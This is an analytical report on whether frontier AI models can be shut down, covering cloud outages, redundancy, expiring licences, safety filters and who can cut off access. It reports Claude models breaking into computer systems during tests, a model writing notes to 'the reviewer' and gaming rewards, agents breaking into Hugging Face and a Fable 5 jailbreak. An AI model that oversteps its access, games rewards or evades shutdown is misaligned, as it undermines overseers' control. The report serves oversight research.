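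We can learn little from that morning about whether the largest clouds fail together. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, mentions press reports of trouble at Cloudflare and Azure but calls the link unproven. WIRED wrote that Cloudflare, AWS and Azure reported no outages.

### When the shared supplier is known

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. When it failed on 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, even though the clouds running the models had not gone down.

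Cloudflare's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change made the database return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file then exceeded a size limit in Cloudflare's software, and the software crashed. Because Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes, the fault spread around the world. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

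This closely matches Ford's example, with Cloudflare as network company C. A customer who used ChatGPT with Claude as a backup relied on two developers and several clouds, but one oversized file cut off both services. The customer needed a way to reach a model without going through Cloudflare, and running the models on another cloud would not have provided one.

Faults can also cross the boundaries inside one supplier. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and other OpenAI services had errors for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an infrastructure provider it did not name. The provider's maintenance system was supposed to work on a few network devices but also worked on others, including some that carried traffic in and out of the provider's regions. It also removed routes that directed traffic across the provider's wider network.

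Service began to recover after three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic, which caused a second wave of errors. OpenAI does not explain what set them off, but a rush of returning traffic can look like an attack. Ford had expected this kind of trouble from automatic controls that different companies design separately.

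Four days earlier, maintenance at a cloud provider had disabled a database in one region. OpenAI moved traffic to other regions and restored service in under an hour (OpenAI, 2026). Having several regions worked well when the fault was in one of them, but the July 23 fault affected the connections between regions, which OpenAI needed to move traffic.

OpenAI has also had a common-cause failure in its own systems. On 21 November 2026, one maintenance job on a database disabled both of the copies that its login service read from, according to *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026). Either copy could have covered for the other if only one had failed. At the worst point, three-quarters of requests to ChatGPT and the API failed.

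Most failures at the big clouds have affected only one company. The AWS failure of October 2025 left Azure and Google Cloud running, though the Google Cloud failure of June 2025 also disabled some Cloudflare services that relied on it. These cases favour having a second cloud, but they cover only a few years, and with a β of 10%, many single failures could occur before the first joint one. Even if two clouds had ten failures in total and shared none, β could easily be as high as 25%.

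Physical attacks can also make rival clouds fail together, because an attacker can choose several sites. In March 2026, strikes hit AWS sites in the Gulf. At one data centre, objects struck the building and started a fire that forced operators to shut off all power, according to Improve the News' *Claude AI suffers major outage amid popularity surge* (2026). Separate zones limit the damage from an accidental fire, but they protect much less in a war, when missiles or drones can reach every data centre in a region, including those of rival clouds.

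A commentator quoted by Improve the News blamed a Claude outage on the damage. That is possible, but Claude was also gaining users quickly at the time, and that alone could have overloaded it. A backup on another continent would protect an AI developer from such strikes better than a second cloud in the same country.

### Software, chips and cryptography

Rival clouds can have separate buildings, networks and staff and still use the same products. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Any Windows computer that ran CrowdStrike's software and received the update could crash, whether it was in an office or rented from any cloud company.

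AI computing has similar common parts, since most clouds rent out Nvidia chips and Nvidia's software for running them. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in separate compartments use a server's chips. A malicious program could use the flaw to escape its compartment and take control of the server. An attacker who knew of the flaw before the clouds patched it could have used the same method on many of them.

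Anthropic has some protection against faults of this kind, because a flaw in Nvidia's software would not affect the Amazon and Google chips it uses. But TSMC's factories make many of the chips for all three designers. Production problems there could leave every cloud short of replacements, though machines already running would keep working.

Cryptography is shared even more widely. Clouds use it to keep data secret, verify logins and confirm that software updates come from their makers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand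 quantum computers, were unaffected.

If attackers could break an algorithm that several clouds use for logins, spreading a service across those clouds would not keep them out, and might even give them more places to try. The beta-factor model describes this risk badly because it treats failures as random events with a stable rate. A mathematical weakness can exist for decades without appearing in outage records, then become usable against all of those clouds on the day somebody publishes it.

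The repair can also cause several clouds to fail together. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish their own moves to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and other companies will probably hurry too. Engineers at many clouds would then be changing login and update systems in the same few months, and a mistake in those systems can lock out the people who need to fix it.

A rushed repair may already have caused an outage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or of a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the National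 Security Agency's outage to work to fix flaws that AI had found. Many other organisations were rushing to fix such flaws at the time.

A company that runs its service on two clouds can reduce this danger by updating one and waiting to see whether it still works before updating the other. But the delay leaves the second cloud open to attack for longer. When a flaw is public and attackers have AI tools to exploit it, the company may have to update both on the same day.

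## When a cloud fails, does the AI stop or does the off switch?

Even if a developer rents several clouds, one will fail from time to time. The effect on the model depends on which part of the cloud fails. If the data plane fails, perhaps because the building loses power, the model stops too, so no off switch is needed. If only the control plane fails, the model may keep answering its users, who may not notice the failure, while nobody can stop its machines or change who has access to it.

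### Why running work outlasts a failed control plane

AWS expects control planes to fail more often than data planes because their work is more complex. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, starting a single rented machine requires the control plane to find a server with room, connect it to a network and to storage, create credentials and apply security rules. Keeping the machine running afterwards is much simpler. For one of its login services, AWS aims for 99.95% availability for signing in, which allows about four hours of downtime a year, and 99.90% for making changes, which allows about nine.

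AWS deals with this by building data planes that keep working without the control plane, a property it calls static stability. Each service continues to follow the last instructions it received. A running machine doesn't need the control plane to stay running or to restart after a reboot. According to AWS's *Static stability*, existing resources stay available even when customers can't "create, modify, or delete" them. This keeps an online shop running during a failure, but a customer who urgently needs to delete something may be unable to.

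Permissions work in a similar way. AWS's master record of permissions for all its commercial regions is in Northern Virginia. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy. If a region loses contact with Virginia, it continues to approve the requests its copy allows, but customers might not be able to add, change or remove permissions. A developer that discovered at that moment that a key had been stolen might be unable to cancel it.

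AWS's *Appendix A* advises customers to prepare for this by creating an emergency administrator account in advance, giving it all the permissions it will need, and locking the password in a vault. Creating the account during the emergency would require the control plane that has just failed. AWS wrote this advice for people restoring a service, but it applies equally to people stopping one.

The emergency account only lets a developer log in. Deleting a machine still requires the control plane, so the developer also needs a way to stop the model's software from inside the machine, without using the control plane. The developer's deployment system may be able to do this throughout the outage if it is already running and doesn't need new credentials.

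AWS also sells a switch that works without the control plane. Its Application Recovery Controller lets customers redirect traffic from a broken site to a working one, using any of five regional addresses that belong to the data plane. A developer that couldn't stop a model's machines could use something similar to cut off users' access to the model. That wouldn't stop a training run or an AI agent that already had its instructions.

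### The AWS failure of 20 October 2025

This failure began in the system that keeps network addresses up to date for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, install it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what went wrong:

1. One of the three copies fell far behind while installing an old list. It had checked that its list was the newest, but only at the start.
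2. Another copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old list, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB in Northern Virginia no longer had an address, so other programs couldn't connect to it. The deletion also left all three copies unable to install another list, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS had three copies for resilience, and the fault arose because two of them were working at once.

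The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day. DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but by then the system that manages rented machines had such a large backlog that it couldn't catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for restoring it.

| What customers in Northern Virginia wanted to do | When they had problems (Pacific time) |
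|---|---|
| Keep using machines that were already running | Never |
| Sign in to the web console with an ordinary user account | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
| Obtain temporary credentials | 11:51 pm to 1:19 am, and 8:31 am to 9:59 am |
| Open, read or update a support case | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Change the state of an existing machine | On some servers, at times between 11:48 pm and 5:28 am |
| Start new machines | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |

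The fifth row matters most for stopping a model. Each physical server holds a lease with AWS's management system that it must renew every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out. The rented machines on those servers kept running, but their state couldn't change until the server got a new lease, and AWS had not restored every lease until 5:28 am. So for up to five hours and 40 minutes, AWS's ordinary controls may have been unable to stop some running machines. AWS mentions machines that were terminated during the outage, so at least some stop orders worked.

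Customers could edit permissions only in the region that had failed, and AWS describes the permission service as impaired for about the first hour and a half. AWS does not report whether customers could make edits, but some edits probably didn't work. Some customers also had trouble signing in to the console in other regions.

Customers who wanted AWS to step in would have struggled to ask, because its support centre locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. AWS had designed the centre to skip an account check if the check returned no result, but during the outage the check returned wrong results instead. AWS's engineers also had trouble with some of their own tools until about 1:15 am.

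This is good evidence that a control-plane failure can leave machines running while disrupting several ways of stopping them. It is weaker evidence that a developer would have been unable to stop its model, because most sign-in problems lasted under two hours and AWS doesn't mention anyone trying to stop an AI model.

### Google's remedy for the failure of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's failure four months earlier began in Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer making each request has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to a feature Google had added to this program two weeks before. The new code crashed if it processed a policy with blank fields. Google had introduced the code one region at a time, but the bug stayed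 hidden because no such policy existed yet.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then began crashing in every region. Its check failed closed, meaning that requests needing its approval failed.

Machines that were already running were less affected. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that, according to Google, the main fault did not directly affect existing rented infrastructure. But the status notice in IsDown's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists both the permission service and Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, among the affected products. A single fault could therefore stop a model that customers reached through Google's platform while another model kept running on rented machines, though its developer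 would have trouble changing permissions.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a "red button" built for that purpose. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because its programs all requested data from the same database at once as they restarted. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page had also gone down. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. A developer in that position might not find out that its model was misbehaving, and so might never try to stop it.

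Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning it can still serve requests when a check breaks. It also promised to test code better and roll out global changes more slowly.

Failing open makes sense for ordinary quotas. Few customers will use far more than their share during a short fault, and Google can charge them for it later, whereas blocking everyone does immediate damage. But a quota can also be a safety measure. If a cloud set a suspicious customer's quota to zero, a quota check that failed open would let that customer start using machines again. A blocked customer who knew how to crash the check would have a reason to do so. Google does not specify in its report which checks will fail open, though it would be surprising if it let requests through without confirming who had sent them.

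A power cut in London on 20 October 2026 also interfered with orders to stop machines. Only one of the region's three zones lost power, but the control systems for the whole region relied partly on records in that zone, and customers moving their work to the other two overloaded what remained. Google Cloud reports that attempts to create, change or delete clusters of machines failed more often than usual. So some customers whose machines still had power probably had more trouble deleting them.

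The London failure also suggests what it would take to stop a model by cutting the power. The building had two main electricity feeds, a standby connection, batteries and diesel generators. It lost power only because one feed was disconnected for repairs, a cable fault cut the other, and a badly configured controller failed to start the generators. To turn the machines off deliberately, staff would have to disable all of these power sources, which would also cut off every other customer in the building. Power returned to the data halls after about 80 minutes, but most customers' machines took six hours to recover, partly because the sudden shutdown left some storage devices in need of repair.

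### Copies that protect the service make shutdown harder

Suppose a developer serves a model from three sites, each available 99% of the time, and the sites fail independently. All three are down at once 0.0001% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), so at least one is up 99.9999% of the time.

Suppose the developer orders the whole service to stop, and each site carries out the order 99% of the time. The probability that all three stop is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. Going from one site to three makes a complete outage 10,000 times rarer, but it makes an incomplete shutdown about three times as likely.

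With n sites, each available with probability a and each stopping on command with probability s, the two results are

chance that the service is up = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

chance that every site stops = sⁿ.

| Separately controlled sites | At least one is up | All of them stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 97.0% |
| 10 | Practically 100% | 90.4% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 36.6% |

Shutting down an AI depends on how many sets of controls it has, not how many copies are running. A thousand copies in one building may all respond to the same command. GPT-6 Astra has at least three sets of controls, at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

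Edward Moore and Claude Shannon worked out the general theory in *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays* (1956). A relay is an electrically operated switch that can fail to close or fail to open when it should. If two relays sit side by side, current flows when either one closes, so the circuit is easier to turn on and harder to turn off. The opposite is true if current has to pass through one relay and then the other. Sites that serve the same model are like relays side by side.

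Moore and Shannon showed that combining the two arrangements can reduce both kinds of error. For example, four relays that each have a 1% chance of failing to turn on and a 1% chance of failing to turn off can be wired in two pairs, so that current can take either pair but has to pass through both relays in it. The circuit then fails to turn on about 0.04% of the time and fails to turn off about 0.02% of the time.

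A developer could do something similar by giving each site two independent ways to stop, such as a command from its own software and a command from the cloud's control plane. If each works 99% of the time and either is enough, a site fails to stop one time in 10,000, and all three sites stop 99.97% of the time. But each site then has two mechanisms that might turn it off by accident.

Engineers can also retry a failed order. If a brief network fault blocked the first attempt, the second will probably work, so 97% is too low for everyday faults. But during an hours-long control-plane failure, every attempt may fail for the same reason.

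Shared causes of failure make backups much less reliable, but their effect on shutdown is mixed. Suppose all three sites take their orders from one system that works 99% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. All three then stop 99% of the time, compared with 97% if each site had its own independent, equally reliable system. But when the shared system fails, all three sites keep running, whereas independent failures usually leave only one running. The average number of sites left running is the same in both cases. If the danger comes from a large volume of misuse, the two arrangements are about equally safe. If one running site is enough to do the damage, for example because a model there could copy its weights elsewhere, the shared system is safer.

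### Permission that expires

An order to stop works only if it reaches the machine. An alternative is to give the machine permission to run for a limited time. If nobody renews the permission, the machine stops without needing a message.

This happened by accident during the AWS failure. Some clusters running Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, became unavailable because their credentials expired before AWS could refresh them. Automatic software tried to replace the machines, but AWS couldn't start new ones. According to AWS, engineers restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began.

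When AWS's server leases expired, the machines kept running, but the control system could no longer manage them. An expiring permission is useful as an off switch only if the work stops when it expires.

Another weakness of short-lived credentials is that somebody may keep renewing them. According to AWS, if a region loses contact with the master record of permissions, customers can still obtain new temporary credentials there for at least 24 hours, and long-term keys work indefinitely. The region relies on its old copy of the permissions, so a user whom the developer had tried to remove could keep renewing access all day.

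A developer could avoid this by making the renewal decision itself. Its login system can attach a label to each session, and a standing rule on AWS can require that label. AWS recommends such labels for granting emergency powers because they work without any change in the control plane. The developer could also take powers away by no longer issuing the label, and users would lose access as their sessions ran out.

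Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied a hardware version of this idea in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under offline licensing, an AI chip would need a licence for a limited amount of use, cryptographically signed by the issuer. The owner could deliver the licence to the chip without connecting the chip to the internet. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop working normally until it received another. A regulator could stop a data centre whose owner ignored its orders, even if the cloud's control plane was down.

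But the issuer would become a single point of failure for service. If it couldn't sign new licences, chips would lose permission to run when their current ones expired, even if their data centres were working. Renting from four clouds wouldn't protect a developer against this failure if all four used the same issuer.

Longer licences reduce that danger but slow down the stop. Suppose each licence lasts for a time L, and the chip gets a new one when a time r remains. At any moment, a chip has between r and L left on its licence. Every chip can therefore survive an issuer outage shorter than r, but a refusal to renew also takes at least r to stop any of them.

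| Licence lasts | Chip renews when this much remains | Issuer outage that every chip survives | Time for a refusal to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 1 day | 15 hours | Up to 15 hours | 15 hours to 1 day |
| 30 days | 10 days | Up to 10 days | 10 to 30 days |

In an outage as long as the one at AWS, every one-hour licence would expire but one-day licences would remain valid. However, a regulator using one-day licences would have to wait at least 15 hours for a dangerous model to stop. Thirty-day licences might be useful against a company that had been breaking the rules for months, but they would be almost no help against a model that was already attacking computers.

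Refusing to renew chip licences would disrupt training sooner than serving, and so would an outage at the issuer. If thousands of chips are training a model together and renew at different times, the first few to expire would halt the run unless engineers had spares. The copies serving a model would drop out gradually, and the last would run for nearly the full length of its licence.

A second issuer would help if it could renew licences when the first was down, but then both would have to refuse before a chip stopped. Three issuers could do better if a chip needed approval from any two. If each issuer independently did the right thing 99% of the time, a legitimate chip would get its renewal 99.97% of the time, and a chip that ought to stop would be refused equally often. Someone who stole one issuer's signing key couldn't keep the chips running with it alone. As with clouds, the calculation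 holds only if the issuers are independent, and they might easily run the same signing software.

### Which way AI safety checks fail

Microsoft screens both requests and answers for the models it sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's. The filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can also look for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. If the filter is down or takes too long, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error message recording that no filtering took place, and Microsoft advises customers to check for it. This protects users if the customer's software discards unscreened answers, but a customer who wants harmful answers can ignore the message.

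Microsoft monitors separately for signs of abuse, so it may still notice an unfiltered request. Its documentation covers only the service Microsoft runs. OpenAI operates ChatGPT's filters, and Microsoft's choice doesn't show what happens if those break.

Google's Gemini models failed the other way on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud reports that a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety filter that all Gemini models share, and business customers received error messages for almost two hours. In effect the filter failed closed, but Google doesn't describe this as a policy, and the overloaded filter may simply have held up everything behind it. Engineers ended the outage by undoing the change and adding capacity to the filter. In this report, unlike the one from June 2025, Google doesn't promise to let requests through next time.

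Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. New sessions on several paid plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The tool also blocks an action if the classifier times out or returns something unreadable, according to the blogger finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*. This is one outsider's reading of the code, and Anthropic could change the behaviour in any update.

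When the classifier is down, the tool falls back on asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company built the mode because users had grown tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying attention to what they were approving. An outage therefore returns the decision to the people whose inattention the classifier was meant to make up for. That is still safer than no check, especially if the agent is working overnight and has to wait for someone to come back.

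| Check | When it breaks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter on Azure | Fails open, with an error message | Microsoft's documentation |
| Google's safety filter for Gemini | Failed closed in February 2026 | One incident |
| Claude Code's check on actions | Fails closed, then asks the user | An outsider's reading of the code |

The checks in these cases all act before an answer or action goes through. Other monitors review activity afterwards for patterns of misuse across many conversations. If one of those monitors breaks, the model keeps running unless the developer has set the service to stop too, so the monitor fails open by default. Microsoft doesn't say on its page what happens to its abuse monitoring in an outage.

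In practice, failing closed also gives engineers a strong incentive to bypass the check, because customers complain and the company loses money while a broken check blocks a popular service. Google's engineers bypassed the quota check in June 2025. During the AWS failure, a faulty health check kept taking working equipment out of service, and AWS's engineers turned off the automatic response to it. Both decisions were reasonable, because neither check was there to contain a dangerous system. A developer whose safety filter failed closed would face the same pressure. The developer could prepare by deciding in advance who may turn the filter off and what the model may still do without it.

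## Who can cut off access, and would they?

A working off switch is useful only if someone is willing to use it. Four kinds of organisation can cut off a frontier model or its users.

| Who | What it can switch off | What it can see | What allows it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own service, any of its users | Training records, and the requests and answers on its own service | It owns the model, and users accept its terms | Minutes to hours |
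| Cloud that resells the model | The model or a customer, on that cloud's platform | Requests on its platform, mostly through automatic scans | Its terms of service | Hours |
| Owner of the data centre | All the machines a developer rents there | Chips, power and network traffic, but not code | The rental contract | A day or less in an emergency, otherwise up to months |
| Government | Lawful access in its own market, or exports from it | Whatever companies report or the law makes them hand over | Export controls, sanctions, the EU's AI Act | Hours to months |

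The owner of a data centre can shut down the most at once but knows the least about what is running there. The developer understands the model best and has often invested the most money in keeping it running.

### A developer pausing its own training

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company afterwards paused outside organisations' security tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for several weeks while engineers built software to detect and block attempts to break out of the practice environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude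 took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review or better monitoring.

A cloud provider couldn't have made such a selective stop, because it can't see which tasks a model is practising. A developer can also undo training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. The model was also finding unintended ways to earn rewards. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

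But Anthropic missed the break-ins when they happened. It found them later, in an investigation it began only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Other organisations ran the tests, and Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards.

The pause was also less disruptive than a full stop would have been. It covered models that weren't yet on sale, so no customer lost access. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so Anthropic's main rival had less chance to get ahead. A few weeks earlier, the two companies had disagreed in public about slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work because its upcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic had insisted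 that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it would last until at least January. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

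These decisions are fairly good evidence that a developer will delay a future product for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that it would withdraw one already earning money.

### Clouds that resell a model

A cloud that sells a model through its own platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, can block a customer there or withdraw the model. The big clouds' standard terms have long allowed them to act quickly. AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's activity creates a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. Google Cloud normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use rules but can suspend the customer at once in an emergency. Microsoft may suspend only as much of the service as necessary, and only while the problem lasts. Developers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic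 negotiate their own contracts, which may give them more protection than the standard terms do.

Reselling also splits the information needed to spot misuse between the developer and the cloud provider. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS sold access both through Bedrock, which keeps customer data within AWS, and through Anthropic's own Claude Platform (AWS, 2026). Anthropic requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If that data stays inside AWS, Anthropic probably needs AWS's help to investigate, and AWS knows less than Anthropic about how the model behaves.

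### Owners of data centres

In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, with about a day's notice. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS wrote to Parler that it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and did not believe Parler could control such material. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to make AWS restore the service. AWS never took Parler back, and the network was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a smaller host called SkySilk.

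Parler needed only ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. A frontier developer cut off in the same way would need to find hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so its training could stop for much longer.

Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, while keeping other contracts with the Israeli military. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the reviewers had relied on the company's business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The unit had probably left before Microsoft acted,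 since the Guardian reported that it had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use AWS instead.

Microsoft learned from journalists what an important customer was doing, and it could not fully check for itself because of privacy rules that most customers want. A company renting chips to an AI developer has the same difficulty.

An ordinary contract can let an owner cut off a frontier developer, as SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic do. Either company can end them with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026). Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease followed by that notice period, and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The companies have since agreed longer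 terms. Neither can now give notice before January 2027, so the earliest possible exit is in early April (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

A notice period of that length lets a provider take back its computing capacity, but it is too slow to stop a model that is already attacking computers. Musk has also claimed a faster power, writing on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did something harmful to humanity. The press release about the deal didn't mention this right, and it is unclear whether the contract does, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). If the right exists, Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity while also running a competing AI developer. An investor quoted in the same article thought the clause mattered less than who would apply it, because Musk "can change his mind".

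### When a government gives the order

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India and is partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off this Indian customer because of European law. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July. Nayara lost its email and Teams messaging, and complained that it couldn't reach its own data either, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

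Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored all services at ten o'clock on the Wednesday morning, before the hearing. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) confirms that service came back within days. The sanctions were still in force, so Microsoft had some choice about the suspension, though it had seemed to have none. The court never had to rule on whether the suspension was lawful, and it left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Meanwhile, Nayara had reportedly begun moving its email to an Indian provider.

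The American government used its power directly on a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got it to identify software flaws that it should not have discussed.

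The timeline below draws on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and a copy of AWS's status notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon shares its findings with administration officials |
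| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written order |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access on Bedrock in all regions |
| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic resisted the government's requests for most of a day. After it received a legal order, the model was offline in under five hours, including on a cloud that ran its own copies. The decision to stop delayed the shutdown more than the technical work did.

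The order was an export control, a rule meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country. American law can treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order barred every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't bar American citizens, but Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If it had checked its users' identities as closely as some researchers want clouds to check their customers', many Americans could have kept their access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises other companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

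The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that Bedrock was also serving the model again on 1 July. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic made several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

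It is much less clear that the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the danger. The company agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process with clear technical grounds.

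In a separate dispute, the Pentagon tried to restrict Anthropic's customers because it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the armed forces from using Claude and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon made two such designations on different legal grounds, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s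 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

A government that can cut off a developer's customers can press the developer to add or remove safeguards. This matters for the view that dependence on a few companies makes AI easier to govern.

The European Commission's powers take longer to use and involve more procedure. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission decides against them, so a contested withdrawal would probably take months. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so the model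 could keep running everywhere else.

### What a stop costs the company that orders it

Most of the companies that could cut off access to a frontier model earn money from it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud providers had rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and that the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment they received on their partners' computing services. Some providers also had the right to be consulted on certain decisions, and access to confidential technical and business information.

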